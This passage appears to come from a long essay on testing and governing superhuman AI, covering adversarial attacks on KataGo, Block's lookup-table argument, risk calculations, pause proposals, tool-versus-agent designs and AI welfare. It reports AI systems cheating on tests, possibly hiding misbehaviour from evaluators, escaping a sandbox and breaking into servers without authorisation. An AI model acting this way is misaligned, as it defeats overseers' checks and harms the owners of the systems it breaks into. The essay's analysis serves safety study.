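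The adversary isn't good at Go, and human amateurs easily beat an early version. It wins by causing KataGo to make serious blunders. In its best-known trick, KataGo encircles one of the adversary's groups, and the adversary gradually surrounds the encircling stones. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to save them. Human experts can learn the trick and use it without a computer's help. In February 2023 the Financial Times reported that Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, had won 14 of 15 games against a top Go program.

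No single scale of ability can represent these results. The adversary scores 97% against KataGo, which by the formula for chess ratings would make the adversary about 600 points stronger. KataGo would in turn rank above every human, yet amateurs can beat the adversary.

KataGo's developers responded by training it on positions from such attacks. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues, including some of the original team, tested this defence and two others by training a new adversary against each.

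| Defence | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| Training on positions from known attacks | 91% |
| Repeated rounds of attack and retraining | 81% |
| A different type of neural network | 78% |

Some of the defences stopped the old attacks, but none stopped the new ones, most of which were variations on the ring trick. KataGo's strength is still real, because people who play normally lose to it. The attackers had a great advantage in being able to practise against KataGo as much as they liked, but anyone with a copy of a machine can do the same. Years of ordinary games against the best human players might never have revealed the weakness.

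METR (2026) describes a related problem with measuring high reliability. Finding the length of task at which a model succeeds 99% of the time would require about 300 very different tasks for each range of lengths. If the tasks weren't varied and realistic enough, the set could leave out the kind that causes failures in actual use.

### Block's machine

These failures all concern behaviour that the tests didn't cover. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block asked whether even perfect behaviour would be enough to show intelligence. He imagined a machine that looks up its replies in an enormous table. It would talk as well as a person, but Block says it has the intelligence of a toaster, because the programmers who filled the table with sensible conversations did all the thinking. In his view, whether behaviour is intelligent depends on what produces it.

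Functionalists, who define mental states by what they do, can deny that Block's machine has a mind but still hold that a machine with the right internal organisation would have one. They define pain as a state that injury tends to cause, that tends to cause wincing, and that combines with beliefs about medicine to make someone reach for an aspirin. Block's machine has no states that interact in this way. If a person learns that her train is late, this one belief can affect what she says about dinner, the weather and her boss, whereas the machine stores each of those replies as a separate entry.

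This is a good defence of functionalism, but it doesn't support describing machines only by their results. Despite the similar names, functionalism takes a machine's internal organisation into account, while a functional description leaves it out.

A better reply is that nobody could build the table, even if it held only sensible conversations. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that each character of ordinary English carries about one bit, which implies about 2³⁰⁰, or 10⁹⁰, sensible texts of just 300 characters. A real machine that converses well for an hour must therefore produce its replies in some more compact way. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber uses similar reasoning in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007) to argue that passing a long enough test is strong evidence of a general ability. Passing doesn't show which method the machine uses, though,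 and some methods may fail in situations that the test didn't include.

### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021) that the best-known argument for catastrophic risk from AI uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. The argument has two premises:

- Machines may become so much more intelligent than people that people lose control of them.
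- Any level of intelligence can go with any goal, which is known as the orthogonality thesis.

According to Müller and Cannon, the claim about losing control needs human-like general intelligence, which includes the ability to ask whether a goal is worth pursuing. The orthogonality thesis needs only instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways to achieve a given goal. If "intelligence" changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow. If it means general intelligence in both, a machine with the goal of making paperclips might think about that goal and give it up. If it means instrumental intelligence in both, Müller and Cannon see no reason to expect a machine that can't think about its goals to escape human control.

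Olle Häggström, a mathematician who writes about AI risk, defended the argument later in 2021. One way to repair it is to use a functional term in both premises, such as the ability to bring about chosen outcomes in almost any area. A machine that is very good at this would have to reason well about goals, including its own, because people who might interfere with it would be reasoning about them too. But thinking about a goal doesn't force anyone to give it up. Suppose you are offered a pill that would make you enjoy cruelty. You may understand that you would be happy after taking it, but you will refuse because you judge the pill by your current values. A paperclip machine could likewise understand every argument against paperclips and reject them all, because accepting them would lead to fewer paperclips.

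This reply removes the ambiguity but shows only that such a machine is possible. People sometimes change their deepest aims after thinking about them, and a machine trained on human writing might too. Whether it would depends on how its goals and reasoning are connected, which the functional definition leaves open by design. Müller and Cannon also accept that a machine with only instrumental intelligence could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

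### What knowledge of the mechanism adds

Chess endgame databases resemble small versions of Block's machine. A database for five pieces plays every such position perfectly. Anyone who knows that it only looks up stored positions can tell that it has no entries for six pieces, which a spectator might not guess after watching it win a thousand games. People who know the mechanism can tell which changes in conditions matter. Researchers who worked out how a small network counted brackets could likewise predict that it would fail on long lists before they tried any.

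A plausible guess about a mechanism needs to be tested. KataGo's original network processes the board through small neighbouring patches, which might explain why it misjudges a large ring of stones. Tseng and colleagues tested this with a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly, and a new adversary still won 78% of its games against it.

Knowledge of the mechanism is most useful when a machine could behave differently because it is being tested. METR was partly reassured that Sol's misbehaviour was so obvious, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR may worry more if future models show much less misbehaviour, because those models may have learned to avoid detection. A machine that has stopped cheating and one that hides its cheating perfectly will get the same test scores. METR says testing a model before release can't determine which kind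 it is, and that evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

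## Whether such machines are worth building

People may have to decide whether to build a superhuman machine before they can be sure it is safe. A simple calculation shows how sure they need to be and how much a better understanding of the machine could help.

### A simple decision model

Suppose a safe machine would bring a benefit of 1, and an unsafe one would cause a catastrophe with a cost of 99. If p is the chance that the machine is unsafe, the expected value of building it is

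(1 − p) × 1 − p × 99 = 1 − 100p

Building nothing has a value of 0, so building pays only if p is less than 1%.

Suppose p starts at 10% and people can check a machine before they use it. Of 1,000 possible machines, 900 would be safe and 100 unsafe. A check that passes every safe machine but misses 20% of the unsafe ones would pass 920 machines, 20 of them unsafe. A machine that passes would still have a 2.2% chance of being unsafe, which is too high. If the check misses only 5% of the unsafe machines, that chance falls to about 0.6%, and the machine is worth building.

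| Check | Safe machines passed | Unsafe machines passed | Risk after passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Misses 20% of unsafe machines | 900 | 20 | 2.2% |
| Misses 5% | 900 | 5 | 0.6% |
| Misses 5% and rejects half of the safe machines | 450 | 5 | 1.1% |

A check that rejects many safe machines can leave a higher risk than a more lenient one, because the unsafe machines it misses make up a larger share of those that pass.

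Tests of behaviour may miss many unsafe machines. If half of unsafe machines behaved well whenever they were tested, even tests that caught all the others would leave a risk of about 5%. Tools for reading a machine's calculations could catch some of the machines these tests miss, so even a partial understanding could be valuable. Readable designs may be less capable, but a readable machine with half the benefit and a 0.2% risk is a better choice than an opaque one with the full benefit and a 2.2% risk.

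Two checks that each miss 20% of unsafe machines would together miss only 4% if their errors were independent, but still 20% if both missed the same machines.

With these numbers, a check that passes every safe machine has to miss fewer than about 9% of the unsafe ones. Researchers could try to measure this by building unsafe machines on purpose. To be 95% confident that the check is good enough, they would need it to catch 32 out of 32. Even then, the result would apply to a superhuman machine only if that machine went wrong in ways similar to the test machines, and nobody can know that in advance.

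### Stakes, rivals and delay

The 1% limit depends entirely on the choice of 99. If success brings a benefit B and catastrophe has a cost C, building pays when

p < B / (B + C)

Two people can therefore agree about how dangerous a machine is and still disagree about building it.

The calculation also assumes that if one developer doesn't build the machine, nobody will. Suppose a careful developer could build one with a 2.2% risk, and a careless rival would otherwise build one with a 10% risk. The careful machine has an expected value of about −1.2, which is worse than no machine but much better than the rival's −9. This is a good argument for building the careful machine only if it stops the rival from building. If both developers build, and their risks are independent, the chance that at least one machine is unsafe is about 12%.

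Waiting is also risky, because people are exposed to other dangers in the meantime. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs these dangers against the risk of launching the machine. In the model, people should wait as long as the proportional yearly increase in the chance of a successful launch is greater than the yearly risk of another catastrophe. For example, if a year of research would raise the chance of success from 95% to 96%, they should wait unless the risk of another catastrophe that year is more than about 1%. Binder was surprised by how easily risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

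The people who choose to take the risk may also value the outcomes differently from everyone else. Binder argues that selfish actors should accept even bigger risks, so spreading safety techniques may not always make the world safer. For example, a reckless company might accept a 30% risk but not a 50% one. If a new technique cut the risk from 50% to 25%, the company would build the machine, and everyone else would go from no risk to a 25% risk.

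### Stopping until a science exists

Yudkowsky and Soares think people should stop trying to build superhuman machines. They believe intelligence can probably be understood, but in *If Anyone Builds It* they say this matters mainly for what to do after a halt. They compare today's AI to alchemy and hope people will one day develop a science as mature as chemistry.

The alignment problem is how to get a machine to pursue the goals that people intend. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that the problem doesn't look fundamentally unsolvable, but that people are nowhere close to solving it. It adds that people probably aren't intelligent enough for their confidence in a solution to be good evidence that the solution works. It therefore suggests making people smarter first.

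They think that p is close to 100% with present methods and that people's checks would miss most unsafe machines. If so, building is a bad bet for almost any B and C. One of their reasons is that training corrects predictions more reliably than goals. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* points out that more data and computing power may fix a machine's mistaken predictions automatically, because predictions can be compared with what actually happens. But there is no simple score for how far a machine is pursuing the goals people want. This is a good reason to expect trouble, but it doesn't establish that disaster is nearly certain.

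The Scientific American opinion piece *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence* also calls for a halt, on the grounds that AI will become inscrutable and uncontrollable. But an inscrutable machine can sometimes be controlled. For example, a short program can limit the dose from a drug pump even if nobody understands the machine that requests it.

Many people who don't share Yudkowsky and Soares's pessimism also want a halt. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the statement's release on 22 October 2025, and by July 2026 the statement had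 more than 71,000 signatures. Requiring public support gives the people who would bear the risk a say in whether to take it. Scientists wouldn't necessarily have to understand the machine to reach a consensus, since they could rely on proofs and tests.

Supporters of a treaty want to stop well before anyone builds a superintelligence because, according to *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, nobody knows where the dangerous line is. A country might still refuse to join or cheat. *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replies that if the leaders of countries like the United States and China believed their own survival depended on a ban, and made clear that they would defend themselves, even a leader who disagreed probably wouldn't defy them. That is plausible if all the leaders think disaster is nearly certain, but one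 who thinks the risk is 10% and the potential benefits are enormous has much more reason to cheat.

A commenter on the forum post announcing *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's treaty proposal for a halt, objects that it would substantially slow practical safety research and has no good exit plan. The same commenter is sympathetic to pausing until people can enhance human intelligence. A halt is therefore easier to defend if people also agree on what research should continue and what evidence would justify ending it.

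### Building at a slower pace

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues for slowing AI progress without stopping it. He gives two reasons for changing his mind about the pace. AI has begun to speed up its own development, which could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. He also thinks that a swarm of agents as badly aligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could have caused catastrophic damage.

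He thinks the 2023 calls to slow down made little sense, because the models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares studying those weak models to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so he believes an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments seek agreements with authoritarian states. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that he wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips so that a slowdown doesn't let China overtake the United States and its allies.

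In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the risk of building AI depends on how carefully people train a machine, how well they can look inside it and whether they will hold it back if something looks wrong. He rejects the comparison to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. This is a useful correction to any calculation that starts with a fixed p. If a year of research reduced the share of unsafe machines that a check misses from 20% to 5%, building a machine would become worth the risk.

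Amodei also calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes people can build it safely. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei doesn't explain this last belief, or why he would find out in time if it were wrong. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether a pause that included everybody would be desirable. The answer would show how much of the case for continuing depends on rivals. Amodei's company profits from continuing, which is another reason to want a fuller argument from him.

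Pacing and stopping differ partly in how long they last. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a July proposal from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, to delay superintelligence until 2040. The proposal would slow research, require more openness from AI companies, and spread power among more companies and countries.

### The cost of waiting

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, and objects to comparing it to Russian roulette. He reasons that about 170,000 people die every day and that a superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

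His simplest calculation considers only people alive today, who he assumes will live another 40 years on average. If a superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they might live about 1,400 years. Launching it therefore increases life expectancy as long as

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any p below about 97%. In the terms used earlier, B is 1,360 years and C is 40 years, so B / (B + C) is 97%.

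That calculation compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom also asks how long people should wait if research steadily reduces the risk. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate now (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), p₀ the risk of launching today, and r the rate at which that risk falls. The best time to wait is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or no time at all if this is negative. At that point, another year of waiting would cost people about as much in ordinary deaths as it would save by making the launch safer. Starting from a 50% risk, the formula gives these results:

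| Yearly fall in risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

It makes sense to wait longest when research progresses at a moderate pace. People gain too little by waiting if progress is slow, and they don't need to wait long if it is very fast.

Bostrom's more detailed versions allow for people caring less about the distant future or about each extra year of a very long life. Few people, for example, would toss a coin to either double their remaining lifespan or die at once. These changes usually lengthen the best wait, but rarely by much.

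He also suggests that safety research would be most productive just after people had built a superintelligence but before they used it widely, because they could study the actual machine. His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the machine quickly and then perhaps pausing briefly before using it. Studying the machine could be dangerous if it can escape, as OpenAI's agents escaped from their sandbox.

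Tests during the pause would help people decide when to launch. In one version, Bostrom assumes that a machine fails each test with a probability equal to its risk. A machine with a 10% risk is then about 1,800 times as likely to pass five tests in a row as one with an 80% risk, so five passes are strong evidence against the higher risk. But it is only 1.8 times as likely to pass all five as a machine with a 20% risk. Such tests can identify very dangerous machines, but they can't establish that a risk is below 1%.

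Some people have more reason to wait than others. If the risk falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's formula implies that a person who expects to live five more years should accept a launch at a 65% risk, while one who expects to live 70 more years should wait until the risk is about 11%. Bostrom thinks that giving extra weight to the worst-off would favour an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor generally have less to lose and more to gain.

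Bostrom's analogy between surgery and launching such a machine has a serious weakness, because a patient can refuse surgery, but a launch would also risk the lives of everyone who would have refused. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the acceleration he takes Bostrom to be defending "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't on its own support any particular policy.

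The biggest assumption is that only people alive today count. In his 2003 essay *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom argued that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point could justify a delay of over ten million years. If civilisation could last for billions of years, such a delay would lose less than 1% of its future, while extinction would lose all of it. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* describes this reasoning and argues against it. Anyone who gives future generations even a modest weight will probably accept far less risk than the 2026 formula allows.

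Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. Research might move to less careful countries or into secret military projects. Companies might keep improving their hardware, so that AI advanced explosively when the pause ended. A temporary ban might also become permanent. These are good reasons to design a pause carefully, but they don't show that a verifiable agreement would do more harm than good.

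### Services and tools

All these positions treat a general superhuman machine as a single thing to build or not build. If machines are described by function, people could instead decide which functions they want and build only those.

The engineer Eric Drexler developed this idea in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. He argued that people could get very general abilities from a large collection of AI services, each doing a limited task with limited time and resources. For example, one service could propose bridge designs, another look for flaws, and a third estimate costs, while people chose what to build. Developing new services could itself be a service, so AI could speed up AI research without any one machine having plans for the world.

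An earlier report, *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler, 2015), describes how developers might obtain such specialists even from an AI that nobody understands. They would ask it to produce the smallest program that can learn new subjects as well as it does. A small program has no room for unnecessary facts or plans. The developers would then teach copies of this program only what each job requires. For instance, a machine that designs aircraft needs physics, but perhaps no knowledge of politics or human language. They could also restart each copy from a saved version after every task, so that it didn't accumulate information about the world.

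This method doesn't require anyone to find or understand a hidden plan in the original program, because the smaller program wouldn't contain it. But it depends on the original AI doing the job honestly. If its honesty is in doubt, Drexler suggests starting from an earlier, harmless version. He also accepts that people may find it hard to judge what a specialist could infer from its lessons, and that safe parts could combine into a dangerous system.

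The physicist Anthony Aguirre argues for tools on more political grounds. *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (2023) claims that people can get nearly all the benefits they want from AI by using safer, more transparent designs instead of superhuman general-purpose machines. If some benefits do need superhuman machines, people can build the machines later, once they judge them safe, but they probably can't undo a decision to build them now.

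In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre argues that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and he recommends building tools that lack at least one of these. AlphaFold, for example, predicts protein shapes better than any person can, but is neither general nor autonomous.

The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* similarly contrasts useful AI tools with superintelligence. But the claim that tools could provide nearly all the benefits is hard to test. A specialized tool might find a cancer drug, but a general machine might find that a method from materials science solves the same problem.

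### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and his colleagues propose a more general tool in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories that fit the data. Another would use those theories to answer questions, giving probabilities instead of a single confident answer.

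Scientist AI could also act as a guard for other machines. Before an agent acted, it would estimate the chance of harm and block the action if the chance was too high. Suppose it gives a 90% probability to a theory on which an action has a 0.1% chance of causing harm, and a 10% probability to a theory on which the chance is 30%. The overall chance of harm is

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.0309

or about 3%. A machine that considered only the most likely theory would have reported a risk 30 times smaller. Keeping several theories in play is a real advantage, but it doesn't help if none of the theories includes the danger. People would also have to tell the guard what counts as harm, so they would face the same problem of specification as with guaranteed safe AI.

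### Why tools might turn into agents

The writer Gwern Branwen gave the best-known argument against relying on tools in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Part of the argument is economic. A tool that recommends trades to a banker will lose to an agent that trades by itself, because the market may have moved before the banker reads the recommendation. Branwen predicted that companies would therefore keep giving machines more freedom to act. This prediction has held up well, since AI companies now sell agents that write and run code on their own.

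Gwern also argues that agents learn better than tools, because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose a material stops working above some temperature, and the limit could be any of 1,024 settings. An agent that chooses its own experiments can find the limit in ten tests by trying the middle setting, then the middle of the remaining half, and so on. A tool that gets results only from randomly chosen settings typically needs more than 1,000 results to find the exact limit.

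*More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* similarly argues that to predict the physical world well, a machine may need to develop a theory, design an experiment to test it, and change the plan when the experiment turns out to need stronger magnets. Even thinking requires choosing what to think about next. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that people can't build a trustworthy superintelligence that only predicts.

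The argument doesn't fully support this conclusion. AlphaZero's search chooses which lines of play to examine, but that doesn't give it any goal outside the game. A predictor could likewise choose its own calculations without trying to change the world, and people could carry out the experiments it suggests. The stronger point is that relying on people would be slow, and a competitor who let the machine run its own laboratory would probably get results first.

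Rewarding a machine for accurate predictions can also give it an incentive to change the world. Suppose a machine forecasts whether a bank will collapse, and its score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. If nobody sees the forecast, the chance of collapse is 50%, and an honest forecast scores −1. But if people see it, a forecast of 99% could cause a panic that destroys the bank, and the machine would score about −0.01. Training the machine only on past events removes this incentive, since no forecast can change what has already happened, but the machine could still develop other goals.

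Tools seem possible, but people may need rules to keep the tools from becoming agents. People could also use a more capable machine only for answers they can check independently, but then they couldn't use it for many valuable jobs.

### Power instead of intelligence

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also think the focus on "intelligence" is misplaced. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they recommend focusing on power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because companies have to reorganise their work before they can make good use of a new technology. People would then have time to decide how much control to give AI.

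On this view, people can control a very capable machine without fully understanding it, by limiting its access, monitoring it and keeping the ability to shut it down. In the decision model, these measures reduce C, the harm from a failure. If C falls from 99 to 9 and the benefit stays at 1, the highest acceptable risk rises from 1% to 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend making society more resilient to accidents and misuse. They oppose restricting AI to a few trusted developers, which could concentrate power and create a single point of failure.

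The emphasis on power is helpful, because a brilliant machine that can only print chess moves is much less dangerous than a mediocre one that controls a power grid. But people don't always decide how much power a machine has. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face's servers without anyone giving them access. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months of his September essay, a more capable swarm could take over many computers across the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that this is a reason for better security, but whether security can improve fast enough depends partly on how capable the attackers become, so intelligence still matters.

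### The machine's own interests

People who call a machine a mind may ask whether it matters morally. If it can suffer, its suffering counts against building it. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) argues that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious or have the kind of agency that makes them matter morally. It recommends that AI companies acknowledge the question, assess their systems and prepare policies for treating them appropriately.

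A description of what a machine achieves can leave out whether it has experiences. Two machines might have the same test scores even though only one has experiences, just as Block's lookup table could hold the same conversation as a person. Yudkowsky and Soares tell readers to think of AI as "artificial prediction and steering" and not as artificial consciousness. Bostrom sets aside the moral status of digital minds, along with other "arcane" considerations. Both choices are reasonable for studying the danger to people, but a machine's consciousness and moral status could affect whether it is worth building.

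Even a small probability that a machine can suffer could matter, because companies can copy machines cheaply. If a company runs ten million copies and each has a 1% chance of being able to suffer, the expected number that can suffer is 100,000. The copies might all be alike in this respect, in which case either none or all ten million can suffer. Copies with good lives would be a reason to build the machines, but nobody yet knows how to tell whether a machine has a good life or any experiences at all.

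The word "mind" can mislead people too. A language model trained on human writing can produce moving sentences about loneliness whether or not it feels anything. If people give moral weight to a machine that has no experiences, they may refuse to switch it off when they should.

Moral standing could also conflict with safety. Researchers test machines by deceiving them about their situation, changing their goals and restarting them from saved versions. These methods are uncontroversial for a tool, but they would need much more justification for a machine with its own interests. Scientist AI might reduce the conflict, since a machine without goals has no plans for people to frustrate. But if consciousness doesn't depend on having goals, such a machine could still suffer.

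The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza suggest building only machines that clearly have moral standing or clearly lack it. This would prevent the worst mistakes, whether mistreating machines that matter or making sacrifices for machines that don't. But people disagree about what consciousness requires, so a strict version of the rule might forbid nearly every general superhuman machine, including one that everybody agreed was safe.
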